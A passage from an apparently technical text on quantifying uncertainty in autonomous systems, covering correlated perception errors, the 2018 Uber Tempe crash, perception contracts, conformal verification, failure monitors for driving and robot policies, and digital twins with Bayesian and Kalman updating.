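If the errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 1 metre, the variance V of the aircraft's position settles at the value that satisfies V = 0.81V + 0.01, which gives the standard deviation of 0.23 metres mentioned earlier. A constant error of 1 metre leaves the aircraft permanently 1 metre off the centreline.

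Real errors usually fall between these extremes, because successive images are similar. In the table, the network's error always has a standard deviation of 1 metre, and only the correlation between successive errors changes.

| Correlation between successive errors | Standard deviation of the aircraft's position |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.23 m |
| 0.5 | 0.37 m |
| 0.9 | 0.71 m |
| 0.99 | 0.96 m |
| 1 (constant within a run) | 1.00 m |

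A test on stored images would give all five networks the same score. Such a test can also rank networks in the wrong order. A network with a constant error of 0.6 metres scores better than one with independent errors of 1 metre, but leaves the aircraft more than twice as far from the centreline.

Error rates per decision can mislead in the same way. Suppose a car's network makes 10 decisions a second and misses a visible pedestrian in 1% of them, or once every 10 seconds on average. If the misses were independent, they would hardly matter, since three in a row would occur about once in 28 hours. But if they come in blocks of 20, perhaps because a dark coat blends into the background, the network fails to detect the pedestrian for two seconds about every 200 seconds. At 44 miles per hour, the car travels 39 metres in that time.

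### The Tempe crash

In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct how its software had interpreted what it had detected. The data recorded no sensor or system failure during the trip.

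| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
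| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it kept losing the evidence that she was moving steadily across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to prevent false alarms from causing extreme manoeuvres. The software was also not designed to brake hard when braking could only make a crash less severe, not prevent it. The safety driver, who had been looking down towards her phone, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

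The changing classifications were a sign of uncertainty, and the car had room to act on it. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and limited how quickly the braking could build up. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop. The recorded speeds and distances imply that it was about 48 metres from the point of impact when it first classified Herzberg as a bicycle, and about 22 metres from it when it recognised the emergency. Braking gently, at 2 metres per second squared, from the second detection 5.2 seconds before impact would have almost stopped the car by the point of impact. This is hindsight, though, and a car that braked for every unstable classification would brake far too often.

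The software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would travel along its lane and that an unknown object would stay still, so averaging these paths, even with perfect probabilities for the three categories, would have given no probability to a path across the road. The useful evidence was the instability of the classification and the positions that the software discarded. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes. According to Fortune (2019), the company told the NTSB that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

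The learned components were only part of the failure. The NTSB's list of contributing factors included Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment, its ineffective oversight of the drivers, and its lack of adequate measures against their complacency.

### Sampling through the pipeline

One way to estimate the system's uncertainty from a network's is to simulate the whole chain many times with randomly drawn errors. The procedure for the aircraft could be as follows.

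1. Draw the lasting part of the network's error, such as a bias from glare, once for the whole run.
2. At each step, draw the short-lived part, add both parts to the true distance, and pass the result to the steering software.
3. Move the simulated aircraft and repeat until the run ends.
4. Repeat the whole run thousands of times and count how often the aircraft leaves its limit.

Step 1 is easy to get wrong because the risk depends on how long the network's errors last as well as how large they are. Suppose the lasting part of the error has a standard deviation of 1.5 metres and the short-lived part 1 metre, for a combined standard deviation of 1.8 metres. Once the aircraft has settled, it is outside its 5-metre limit in about 1 run in 1,000. If the engineers instead drew a new error with a standard deviation of 1.8 metres at every time step, the aircraft's position would have a standard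 deviation of only 0.41 metres, and the estimated risk would be practically zero, even though the uncertainty for a single image is the same. The mean and variance that a network outputs for each image do not show how long its errors last, so engineers have to estimate that from complete runs.

Sampling also works for chains with several learned components. In a car, the software could sample a category for each object, then a path given that category, and then compute the car's response. But the result includes only the possibilities that someone has modelled, and in Tempe the crossing path was not among them.

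### Perception contracts

Instead of estimating how often errors cause harm, engineers can work out how much error the system tolerates. A perception contract, as Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define it, gives a set M(x) of acceptable network outputs for each true state x. It refers to a set R of safe states that the system should never leave, and it has to meet two conditions:

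- **Conformance:** in every state in R, and in all the environmental conditions that the contract covers, the network's output lies in M(x).
- **Correctness:** if the system is in R and the controller receives any output in M(x), the next state is also in R.

For the simplified aircraft, R contains all positions within 5 metres of the centreline. Suppose the contract allows errors of up to ε metres. From the edge of R, the next position is at most 0.9 × 5 + 0.1ε metres from the centreline, which stays within 5 metres as long as ε is 5 or less. The aircraft is then safe whatever the order of the errors, so nobody has to estimate how long they last. The tolerance can also vary with position. An aircraft on the centreline could survive a single error of 50 metres, because one step would take it only as far as the limit. (A real aircraft has to turn first, and the turn takes time to reverse,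 so its contract would be much stricter.)

Mathematical analysis can prove correctness if engineers know the system's dynamics. Conformance is harder to prove because it concerns how a network behaves on images that nobody has collected yet. Engineers normally check it on data.

A contract cannot be used directly in operation because the true state is unknown. Miao and colleagues therefore invert it to find the states that could have led to the current output. They train a Bayesian neural network to estimate this set and give the controller the riskiest state in it. If a camera network estimates that the car ahead is 30 metres away, but the true distance could be from 22 to 33 metres, the cruise control acts as if it were 22 metres.

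Miao and colleagues tested the method on 45 simulated cruise-control scenarios in which perception errors had led to safety violations, some of them in rain or fog. The correction prevented the violation in 33 scenarios (73%), and the corrected runs took only 2.8% longer on average. They attribute the other 12 violations to failures of conformance, where the estimated set did not properly cover the possible states. These results make the monitor worth having, but the formal argument for safety depends on conformance.

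### Error bounds that depend on the state

Conformal prediction can supply the missing bound on the network's error, which holds with a stated probability. Reachability analysis then calculates every state the system could reach if the errors stay within that bound. If none of these states is unsafe, the system is safe with at least the same probability.

Using a single error bound for all states can make the result far too pessimistic. Suppose the runway network's error is at most 0.5 metres when the aircraft is within 2 metres of the centreline, but up to 2 metres when it is further out. An aircraft starts within 1 metre of the line. With a bound of 2 metres everywhere, the calculated range of positions grows to 2 metres on each side. With both bounds, it shrinks towards 0.5 metres on each side, because the aircraft never enters the region where the error can be larger.

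Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, automate this approach:

1. Divide the possible states into regions, and divide the allowed miss rate among them. For a total of 5%, five regions might get 1% each.
2. For each calibration run, record the largest error in each region.
3. Apply split conformal prediction in each region to get its error bound.
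4. Calculate the reachable states, using the bound for whichever region the system is in.

The chance that any bound fails during a run is at most the sum of the regional miss rates, so the calculated sets contain the whole run with at least 95% probability. A search algorithm chooses the regions and their miss rates. It gives extra weight to regions that the system visits often and to early steps, whose errors have the most time to grow.

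The tests compared these bounds with the method of Cleaveland and colleagues, which varies the bound by time step instead of by state. In the first test, Mountain Car, a simulated car had to rock back and forth to climb a hill while a network estimated its position from blurred images. With seven regions, the reachable sets were 21% smaller than the best time-based result, and the bounds held in 95.2% of test runs, compared with 94.2%. With only two or three regions, the sets were larger than that time-based result. In the second test, a simulated model racing car used laser measurements to take a corner. The state-based sets had almost the same total area as the time-based sets (2.456 and 2.469 square metres), but the verified distance from the wall was about a centimetre greater.

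The calculation is slow, and the best Mountain Car result took 256 hours, about five times as long as the time-based method. When the reachable set spans several regions, or the controller could respond in more than one way, the analysis has to follow each branch separately. Geng and colleagues merge similar branches to save time, but this makes the sets larger. Limiting the racing car to 25 branches instead of 300 cut the time from 213 to 49 hours, but it also reduced the verified distance from the wall from 21 to 9 centimetres. Engineers could accept such delays before deployment, but they would have to recalibrate and repeat the analysis after retraining the network. Like other conformal guarantees, this one no longer holds if the controller or the conditions change.

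### Predicting failures from a network's uncertainty

Nobody can carry out such an analysis for a large road network or a long list of weather conditions. A simpler option is to test whether a neural network's uncertainty rises before the whole system fails. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, a 2024 study by Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, tested this on 265 failures in which a simulated car left the road.

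A small network steered the car from camera images at a constant 30 miles per hour. It had learned to drive only in sunny conditions. Some failures occurred in rain, fog, snow or darkness, and others in sunshine after researchers introduced faults into the network. The monitor took the highest uncertainty score in each one-second window and raised an alarm if that score exceeded a threshold based on normal sunny runs.

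The study used the F3 score, which gives recall R much more weight than precision P because a missed failure is worse than a false alarm:

F3 = 10PR / (9P + R)

The results are averages over the three sets of failures and over alarms one, two and three seconds ahead.

| Monitor | Precision | Recall | F3 | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 5 | 78% | 94% | 90% | 2.5 ms |
| Ensemble of 50 | 96% | 94% | 94% | 17.7 ms |
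| Dropout, 32 runs | 37% | 92% | 76% | 13.6 ms |
| Dropout, 128 runs | 36% | 88% | 74% | 46.9 ms |
| SelfOracle | 60% | 79% | 75% | 12.8 ms |
| ThirdEye | 24% | 88% | 66% | About 105 times an ensemble's |

The dropout monitors scored between 73% and 76%, about the same as SelfOracle, an earlier monitor that measures how badly an autoencoder rebuilds the camera image. Ensembles beat SelfOracle and the other baseline, ThirdEye, which uses maps of the parts of the image that most influenced the steering network. The ensemble of five was also the fastest, because its small networks could run in parallel.

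The F3 scores are high despite many false alarms. In extreme weather, the ensemble of five detected every failure and scored 87%, though only 42% of its alarms were correct. A monitor with a recall of 100% and a precision of 19% would score about 70%. Grewal and colleagues write in the abstract that ensembles detect most failures without any false alarms, which is true of the ensemble of five on the deliberately faulty networks but not on average. They also reported each monitor's results at the threshold that worked best on these failures, so a threshold fixed in advance would probably do worse.

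Earlier warnings were less reliable. The F3 score of the ensemble of five fell from 96% one second before a failure to 80% three seconds before. In moderate weather, its recall at three seconds was only 70%. Earlier work in the same simulator had found three seconds sufficient to avoid a failure, so the three-second figures matter most for a handover to a driver or a fallback controller.

The study used one simulator, one small network and one task, lane keeping. In lane keeping, a steering error quickly takes the car off the road, so the network's uncertainty and the system's uncertainty are unusually closely related. In city traffic, the danger also depends on what other road users do, so a forecast of the safety metric may be more useful than the steering network's uncertainty. Running a network five times would also take much more computation if it had billions of weights.

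### Failure monitors for robot policies

Large robot policies that follow written instructions are also known as vision-language-action (VLA) models. The velocity-field comparison described earlier requires a second policy, but monitors that need less computation use the outputs or internal activity of a single policy.

OpenVLA, a policy with 7 billion weights, chooses each of seven movement components from 256 options. The entropy of these choices is an obvious measure of uncertainty. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* that averaging this entropy over a run did no better than guessing at identifying failures on long household tasks in simulation. Its AUROC, the chance that a monitor ranks a random failed run above a random successful one, was 0.47, while guessing would give 0.5.

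Averaging entropy over a whole run hides brief spikes in uncertainty. Suppose a failed run has 280 steps with an entropy of 1 bit and 20 steps at 4 bits, when the gripper misses a cup. Its average is 1.2 bits, lower than a successful run at a steady 1.3 bits. Tang and colleagues instead averaged the entropy over short windows and took the highest window, which raised the AUROC to 0.70. Giving more weight to jerky movements and to the most important movement components raised it to 0.84. The AUROC was 0.72 with settings tuned on a different set of tasks, a better guide to performance on new tasks.

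Other monitors examine the movements the network outputs instead of its uncertainty. *How VLAs Fail Differently* (Gupta, 2026) compared several signals on three simulated robot policies. VQ-BeT picks movements from a learned list, Diffusion Policy gradually refines random numbers into a smooth path, and ACT outputs short sequences of movements. The table gives the AUROC for each.

| Signal | VQ-BeT | Diffusion Policy | ACT |
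|---|---|---|---|
| How often movements reverse direction | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Jerk (sudden changes in acceleration) | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Violations of a speed limit | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.52 |

Jerk predicted failure well in VQ-BeT, which switches abruptly between items on its list, but did worse than guessing in Diffusion Policy, whose failed movements can be smooth. Gupta describes speed checks as the most common safety mechanism in code for deploying these policies, but they predicted failure poorly. Gupta concludes that no single monitor works for all architectures and that engineers should match the monitor to the policy.

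That conclusion is right about jerk and speed but too strong for the data as a whole, because reversals predicted failure in all three policies. The evidence for reversals is limited, though. Gupta calculated the signals over whole episodes, so part of the effect may come from a robot that has already failed and is moving back and forth. ACT was also tested on a different task from the other two policies, and the study did not include OpenVLA or any real robot.

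A monitor can instead learn to recognize a particular policy's failures. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network on a policy's internal activity, using only each run's final outcome as the label. SAFE (2025), another monitor, labels every step of a failed run as a failure, including the many steps before anything went wrong. Hide-and-Seek requires only that the highest failure score in a failed run exceed the highest in a successful one, and that scores be higher after the sharpest rise than before it. Conformal prediction on successful runs then sets the alarm threshold.

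Park and colleagues tested this method on OpenVLA and two other VLA models, π0 and π0.5, which generate movements by flow matching. It beat the best earlier trained monitor by up to 11.7% in balanced accuracy. The method can therefore work across quite different architectures, but each policy needs its own trained monitor and examples of failure. The tests also show that detectors of unfamiliar activity work poorly on new tasks, where almost everything is unfamiliar. For OpenVLA, a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance had a balanced accuracy of 67% on familiar tasks and 51% on new ones.

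A classifier can score well in such tests and still raise too many alarms. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, covered part of OpenVLA's camera image with a black rectangle, which cut its successes from 57 to 17 in 100 episodes. A simple classifier on the policy's internal activity distinguished steps shortly before a failure from other steps with an AUROC of 0.97. But when they shifted the camera image instead, the AUROC was only 0.69, and on unaltered images the classifier raised 3.3 warnings per episode on average. Some of those warnings may have been justified, since OpenVLA often fails on unaltered images too. The AUROC of 0.97 is probably optimistic, because Mahato and Ren trained and tested the classifier on the same tasks from the same starting positions.

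There is less evidence from real robots. In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) trained a world model on successful runs of a two-armed robot handling data centre cables. A world model is a network that, in this case, predicts the robot's next camera images and joint positions. They used the spread of its predictions as an alarm signal, which often rose before the robot dropped a cable. The monitor classified 92.0% of runs correctly, compared with 89.3% for the best earlier method. But the test included only 7 normal and 9 failed runs, so one run changes the accuracy by about 6 percentage points, and the lead could easily be due to chance. A technician was steering the robot remotely, so the test does not show how well the monitor would detect the failures of a learned policy.

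## What a digital twin is, and how far it can itself be trusted

When engineers use a simulation to estimate how often an aircraft will leave its limit, the accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the simulation matches the aircraft. A digital twin has to maintain that match. *The Digital Twin Landscape* (US National Academies, 2024) defines a digital twin as a set of virtual constructs that mimics the structure, context and behaviour of a system. Data from the system must update the twin as the system changes, and the twin must be able to predict and inform decisions. Information therefore flows in both directions between the system and its twin. The term emerged at NASA around 2010, but weather forecasters had long combined models with measurements in a similar way.

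### Models, shadows and twins

*Digital Twin in manufacturing* (Kritzinger and Karner, 2018) distinguishes a digital twin from a digital model and a digital shadow by how data move.

| | From machine to model | From model to machine |
|---|---|---|
| Digital model | By hand | By hand |
| Digital shadow | Automatically | By hand |
| Digital twin | Automatically | Automatically |

The National Academies use a looser definition, in which the return path may run through a person. One of their examples is a model of an aircraft engine that engineers update after each flight and use to plan maintenance. Under the table's definitions, that model would be at most a digital shadow. The looser definition suits safety work better, because a warning that makes a pilot stop can protect people as well as an automatic command can.

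A driving simulator fed with logs from a fleet of cars is a borderline case. If engineers occasionally load logs to test new software, it is a digital model. If the logs continually update its roads and traffic, and the results help determine which software the fleet runs, it could count as a twin of the fleet. The National Academies' definition allows this because it includes systems made up of other systems. The simulator is still not a twin of any one car, because it would not show that a particular car has worn brakes.

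World models, like the network that predicted a cable-handling robot's camera images, are also hard to classify. The survey *Digital Twin AI* includes them in its account of digital twins. But if engineers train a world model on recordings from many robots and then fix its weights, it starts each prediction from the current camera image and learns nothing lasting about the individual robot it is used with, such as that its gripper is loosening. It becomes a twin of that robot only if the robot's own data keep correcting it and its predictions affect what the robot does.

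Most published "digital twins" do not meet either definition. Chen and colleagues, citing a review by Kreuzer and colleagues, report that fewer than 10% of studies demonstrate feedback from the virtual to the physical side. All 149 studies in that review combined a twin with artificial intelligence, so the figure may not apply to twins in general. The review also found that only a small portion of the studies used real-time data from a physical system. Companies may run complete twins that they never publish, but the people who advised the committee behind the National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024) also felt that publicity about twins outweighed the evidence of success.

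### Parameters, equations and approximations

Suppose a twin predicts how far the taxiing aircraft will roll after the command to brake. Its equation is

η(v, b) = v² / (2b)

where v is the speed and b is the deceleration that the brakes produce. In this invented example, the true value of b is 2.5 metres per second squared. The real brakes also take half a second to act, which the equation leaves out. From 10 metres per second, the aircraft therefore rolls 5 metres before braking begins and 20 metres after, or 25 metres in total.

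The twin's prediction can be wrong for three reasons. Let η(x, θ) be the model's prediction in conditions x with parameters θ, and ζ(x) what really happens. Let θ\* be the best parameter values, and θ̂ the engineers' estimates of them.

- **Parameter error** is η(x, θ\*) − η(x, θ̂). If the engineers estimate b as 2.6, the equation gives 19.2 metres instead of 20.0, an error of 0.8 metres.
- **Model discrepancy**, or model-form error, is δ(x) = ζ(x) − η(x, θ\*). Here it is the 5 metres that the aircraft rolls before the brakes act.
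- **Approximation error** is η(x, θ̂) − s(x, θ̂), where s is a fast substitute for the model, called a surrogate. An equation this short needs no surrogate, but a detailed simulation of tyres may take hours, so engineers train a network to imitate it. If the network gives 19.0 metres instead of 19.2, the error is 0.2 metres.

Adding the three errors to the surrogate's output gives the true distance, 19.0 + 0.2 + 0.8 + 5.0 = 25.0 metres.

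Approximation error is the easiest to measure, because engineers can run the surrogate and the full simulation on the same inputs without touching the aircraft. Measuring parameter error requires braking tests. If b has a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard deviation of the predicted distance is about 0.8 metres at 10 metres per second and 3.2 metres at 20. More tests would reduce both figures but would not remove the discrepancy. Removing it requires a better equation or an explicit correction.

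### When data cannot separate parameters from discrepancy

Kennedy and O'Hagan proposed such a correction in 2001. Their method estimates the parameters and the discrepancy together, from the equation

y = ρη(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

where y is a measurement, ε is its noise, and ρ is a scale factor that engineers often set to 1.

1. Run the simulation for a selection of conditions and parameter values, and fit a Gaussian process to the results. This serves as the surrogate, and its variance describes the approximation error.
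2. Choose a prior distribution for θ and a second Gaussian process for δ. The second one expresses how large the discrepancy might be and how smoothly it changes with the conditions.
3. Apply Bayes' theorem to measurements from the real machine, which gives a joint distribution for θ and δ.
4. Predict with the model plus the discrepancy, including the uncertainty of both.

Leaving out δ can make a twin's estimates wrong while their calculated uncertainty is small. Suppose engineers measure 100 stops from 10 metres per second, and the stopping distances average 25 metres with a standard deviation of 1 metre. Without a discrepancy term, the best fit is b = 2.00, with a standard deviation of only 0.008. The true value of 2.5 is about 60 standard deviations away.

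Including δ avoids this false precision but creates another difficulty, because for any value of θ, some function δ makes up the whole difference between the model and reality. The table gives two explanations of the same stopping distances.

| Speed | True distance | Model with b = 2.5 | Discrepancy | Model with b = 2.0 | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 7.5 m | 5.0 m | +2.5 m | 6.25 m | +1.25 m |
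| 10 m/s | 25 m | 20 m | +5 m | 25 m | 0 |
| 20 m/s | 90 m | 80 m | +10 m | 100 m | −10 m |

Both fit every row exactly, as would any other value of b paired with its own discrepancy. Further measurements of stopping distance therefore cannot distinguish between them, so the choice depends on the prior. If all the tests took place near 10 metres per second, a prior that gives more weight to small discrepancies will favour the wrong value, 2.0.

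The choice hardly affects predictions at 10 metres per second. At 5 metres per second, a twin with b = 2.0 and no discrepancy would predict a stop 1.25 metres too short. A mechanic relying on that twin might also replace good brake pads because b seemed to be 20% low, when the real problem was a slow valve. To choose correctly, engineers need to know something about the form of the discrepancy (a delay adds distance in proportion to speed) or measure another quantity, such as the time at which the brake pressure rises.

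### Comparing a twin with its machine

Engineers usually check a twin by comparing its output with a sensor reading, but the reading is uncertain too. Deantoni, Muñoz and colleagues (2024) show how to make this comparison in *Quantifying and combining uncertainty for improving the behavior of Digital Twin Systems*, using an incubator as the example. The incubator is an insulated box with a heater, a fan and temperature sensors, and a controller switches the heater on and off to keep the temperature steady.

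Each sensor is accurate to ±0.5 °C. Treating every error in that range as equally likely gives a standard deviation of 0.5/√3 = 0.29 °C, or 0.20 °C for the average of two sensors. This stays constant over time. The twin's uncertainty grows, because it calculates each temperature from the one before. After 2,500 seconds without correction, its standard deviation was 2.52 °C, which means a 95% interval of about ±5 °C. (The revised version of the paper prints ±2.52 °C, which is only one standard deviation.)

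Deantoni and colleagues call a twin reliable if its uncertainty is below a limit that depends on its purpose. For a twin of an incubator, an error of a few degrees may not matter when choosing the power supply, but it could matter when controlling the temperature, because hens' eggs hatch only between about 35 and 40.5 °C.

They call the twin and the machine consistent if their 95% intervals overlap. The degree of consistency is

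length of the overlap / length of the range that the two intervals cover together

The degree of overlap is 0 if the intervals do not meet, and the paper sets it to 1 if one lies inside the other. Suppose the sensors give 37.0 °C with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the twin gives 37.6 °C with a standard deviation of 0.3. The intervals run from 36.6 to 37.4 and from 37.0 to 38.2, so the degree is 0.4/1.6 = 0.25. The paper suggests 0.05 as a possible alarm threshold, so these values would not raise an alarm.

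If the values are consistent, the method averages them, weighting each by one over its variance. In this example, the result is 37.2 °C with a standard deviation of 0.17 °C, which is smaller than that of either original value. When the twin's standard deviation approaches its limit (0.3 °C in the experiments), the method resets the twin to the combined temperature.

Each time the heater switched in 100 simulated runs, Deantoni and colleagues recorded the difference between the temperature the controller used and the true temperature.

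| Temperature used by the controller | Mean error | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors only | −0.06 °C | 0.22 °C |
| Twin only | −0.22 °C | 0.28 °C |
| Both combined | 0.01 °C | 0.16 °C |

Combining the twin with the sensors reduced the spread by 29% compared with the sensors alone. But the "true" temperature also came from differential equations, so the test probably contained little model discrepancy. The averaging assumes independent errors, and a biased sensor would break this assumption by pulling the twin towards its readings at each reset.

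The consistency check matters most when conditions change. In another simulation, the lid opened after 600 seconds. The method detected the disagreement within a few control cycles and switched the heater off, while an ordinary controller kept heating for the remaining half hour or so. Averaging without this check could have hidden the open lid. Deantoni and colleagues acknowledge that a purpose-built alarm could also have detected the open lid.

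The check uses 95% intervals but is more lenient than a conventional 95% test. With standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.3 °C, the intervals stop overlapping only when the values differ by more than 1.0 °C. The difference has a standard deviation of √(0.2² + 0.3²) = 0.36 °C, so a conventional 95% test would raise an alarm at about 0.7 °C. A more serious weakness is that a very uncertain twin can pass the check with almost any sensor reading. If the twin gives 33 °C with a standard deviation of 2.52 °C and the sensors give 37 °C, the sensors' interval lies inside the twin's, and the degree of consistency is 1. Engineers should therefore apply the reliability limit first and count agreement as evidence only when both intervals are narrow.

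### Tracing uncertainty to submodels

A twin of a whole aircraft would contain several submodels, perhaps one for the camera network's errors, one for the brakes and one for the wind. If the twin's forecast is too uncertain, engineers need to know which submodel to improve. In *Quantifying and Attributing Submodel Uncertainty in Stochastic Simulation Models and Digital Twins*, Ghasemloo, Eckman and Li (2026) use the law of total variance to separate uncertainty about the submodels from random variation between simulation runs. They then work out how much each submodel contributes to the uncertainty.

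1. Make several versions of each submodel, either by retraining it on random resamples of its data or by drawing from a Bayesian posterior.
2. Choose combinations of versions in which each version appears equally often. Four submodels with eight versions each have 4,096 possible combinations, of which one of the experiments used 512.
3. Run the simulation several times for each combination.
4. Fit a regression tree, which repeatedly splits the results into two groups according to the version of one submodel. Credit each submodel with the average reduction in squared error from its splits, and count what remains as random variation.
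5. Repeat step 4 on resampled results and average the scores, because a single tree can change a lot with small changes in the data.

They first tested the intervals that this sampling produces on an artificial problem with a known answer. The simulation had two random inputs and two functions that transformed them, all estimated from 50 observations. Intervals that ignored uncertainty about these submodels contained the true answer in 61 of 100 repetitions. Including uncertainty about the inputs raised this to 82, and including the functions as well raised it to 87. The first increase is large, but the second could be due to chance, although the experiment does show that the usual practice of considering only the inputs omits some of the uncertainty.

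The second test used a twin of a contact centre, which predicted customers' waiting times from the state of the queues every half hour. A simulation stood in for the real centre. With conventional statistical submodels, the arrivals, patience and service times of one customer group contributed most to the uncertainty. With Bayesian submodels, and neural networks for routing customers to staff, one of the routing networks contributed most. The scores therefore depend on how engineers build the submodels as well as on the system, and they need recalculating after any redesign.

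The scores also measure only variance. If every version of the brake submodel leaves out the same delay, the versions agree and the submodel appears harmless, just as an ensemble's disagreement misses an error that all its members share. Ghasemloo and colleagues therefore add a check that averages the difference between the twin's prediction and the observed result over many states. In the contact centre, the intervals for this average were −0.33 to −0.12 for the conventional submodels and −0.61 to −0.38 for the Bayesian ones. Both intervals are below zero, so the twin predicted waits that were too short on average.

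### A fault detector trained on a power line's twin

Engineers often use a twin to generate training data for situations that the real machine has rarely or never been in. Das, Gjorgiev and Sansavini (2023), in *Uncertainty-aware deep learning for digital twin-driven monitoring*, studied what happens to the twin's errors when it is used this way. They modelled a 26.5-kilometre power line in Switzerland with 26 segments. They had measurements of the current at both ends, but only from when the line was healthy.

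They fitted a physics-based model to these measurements with a genetic algorithm, a randomised search method. Ten searches gave ten sets of parameters, and therefore ten twins of the same line. In each twin, they simulated faulty insulation by multiplying the capacitance of one segment by 2 to 10. They generated 15,000 short recordings from each twin and used them to train neural networks to identify the faulty segment or recognise a healthy line, with 27 possible answers.

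Ordinary networks trained on one twin were right on 79% to 98% of new recordings from the same twin, depending on their design, but on only 3% of recordings from the other nine twins, about the same as guessing. A network that also learned to output its own variance did no better, at 4%. An engineer who had built only one twin would have seen up to 98% accuracy and had no reason to doubt the network.

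Another type of network takes the mean and variance of each input signal across several twins and passes both through all its layers. Das and colleagues trained it on seven twins and tested it on the other three. Its accuracy on those three was 5 to 15 percentage points lower but still above 85%. Much of the benefit may come from averaging the signals, because ordinary networks trained on the mean of all ten twins performed about as well.

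That result is hard to transfer to the real line. The test signals were averages over three twins, whereas the line has one true set of parameters and produces one signal. Das and colleagues suggest estimating the mean and variance from repeated measurements or from the sensor's noise, but those figures would describe the measurements rather than the uncertainty about the parameters. All ten twins also share the same equations, so the differences between them do not measure model discrepancy. There were also no measurements of real faults, so nobody could check whether any of the detectors would find one.

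### Whether a twin only moves the uncertainty

The power-line study supports the general objection that a digital twin only moves uncertainty into the twin itself, where a detailed simulation may make it harder to notice. Engineers build a twin because they are unsure how a machine or its learned components will behave, but they are also unsure of the twin's parameters, equations and surrogates.

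A twin turns the uncertainty into numerical predictions that engineers can test against measurements. If a twin predicts an aircraft's stopping distance with a 95% interval, engineers can check the prediction every time the aircraft brakes. Over 200 stops, about 10 should fall outside their intervals. If 30 do, the twin is overconfident, and the engineers can look for the cause in its parameters, equations or surrogate. The National Academies conclude that such checks must continue as long as the twin is in use, because the machine, its sensors and the decisions that depend on the twin all change.

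This reply is convincing only for conditions in which someone has taken measurements. Engineers could compare the twins with the healthy power line every day and still not learn which twin, if any, was right about faults. Rare and dangerous conditions are often the reason for building a twin, and the National Academies list validation outside the range of existing data among the problems that still need research. Two hundred good predictions on dry concrete are little evidence that a twin will be right about snow. Before relying on it there, the engineers would have to make some stops on snow, starting at low speed with plenty of runway ahead.

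## Updating a digital twin from operational data

The engineers could use a braking test on snow to correct the twin as well as check it. Software makes such corrections by recursive Bayesian updating, which applies Bayes' theorem whenever data arrive, starting each time from the previous result.

### From one measurement to a filter

Suppose the twin contains an effective friction coefficient, which sums up how well the aircraft's tyres and brakes slow it on the current runway. The estimate is 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.10. A braking test then gives 0.30, also with a standard deviation of 0.10. If both distributions are normal, the update again weights each value by one over its variance:

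- K = P / (P + R)
- new estimate = old estimate + K × (measurement − old estimate)
- new variance = (1 − K) × P

where P is the variance of the old estimate, R is the variance of the measurement, and K is the gain. Here P and R are both 0.01, so K is 0.5. The estimate moves halfway, to 0.40, and its standard deviation falls to 0.07. If a second test also gives 0.30, the gain is one third, and the estimate becomes 0.37 with a standard deviation of 0.06.

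The new standard deviation does not depend on the test result. A reading of 0.05 would be more than three standard deviations from the twin's prediction, yet the updated estimate would be 0.275 with the same standard deviation of 0.07. Engineers therefore need a separate consistency check, like the one for the incubator.

If the twin treats the coefficient as constant, the gain keeps shrinking. After 99 tests it is about 1%, and five more tests on a newly icy runway would close only 5% of the gap to the new value. A Kalman filter avoids this by adding variance before each update to allow for change since the last one. With an added variance of 0.0025 (a typical change of 0.05 between tests), the gain settles at 0.39, and five tests close 92% of the gap. However, the standard deviation never falls below about 0.06, whereas the constant version would have reached 0.01.

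A Kalman filter describes the coefficient with a single bell-shaped curve. A particle filter keeps perhaps 1,000 guesses, or particles, and weights each one by how well it predicts the new measurement. It then copies the particles with high weights and drops those with low ones. Suppose 900 particles are at 0.50 (a dry runway) and 100 are at 0.15 (ice). A reading of 0.30 raises the probability of ice from 10% to 21%, and the filter keeps both possibilities, which a single bell-shaped curve cannot do. But a particle filter needs many more particles as the number of parameters grows. It also cannot find a value far from every particle, so engineers usually add small random changes to the copies.

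Sampling the full posterior distribution is usually too slow for frequent updates because each update can take thousands to millions of simulations, as Chen and colleagues note in their review. They also warn that operational data may not reveal the parameters at all. For example, an aircraft that always brakes gently provides little information about how hard it could brake.

The right gain depends on how fast the system changes, which engineers may not know. *Change-Aware Self-Adaptive AI-Aided Kalman Filters With Neural Change Point Detection* (Zhang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) builds on KalmanNet, a filter whose gain comes from a neural network. A second network monitors the first one's internal features for signs that it has become unreliable, and adjusts how strongly the filter learns from new data. In simulations with inaccurate models, the method consistently beat other learned filters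 and came close to the best classical filter, which had full knowledge of the system.

### Correcting equations and retraining networks

To correct model discrepancy during operation, engineers can keep the twin's equation and add a learned term δ:

next state = equation's prediction + δ(state, command)

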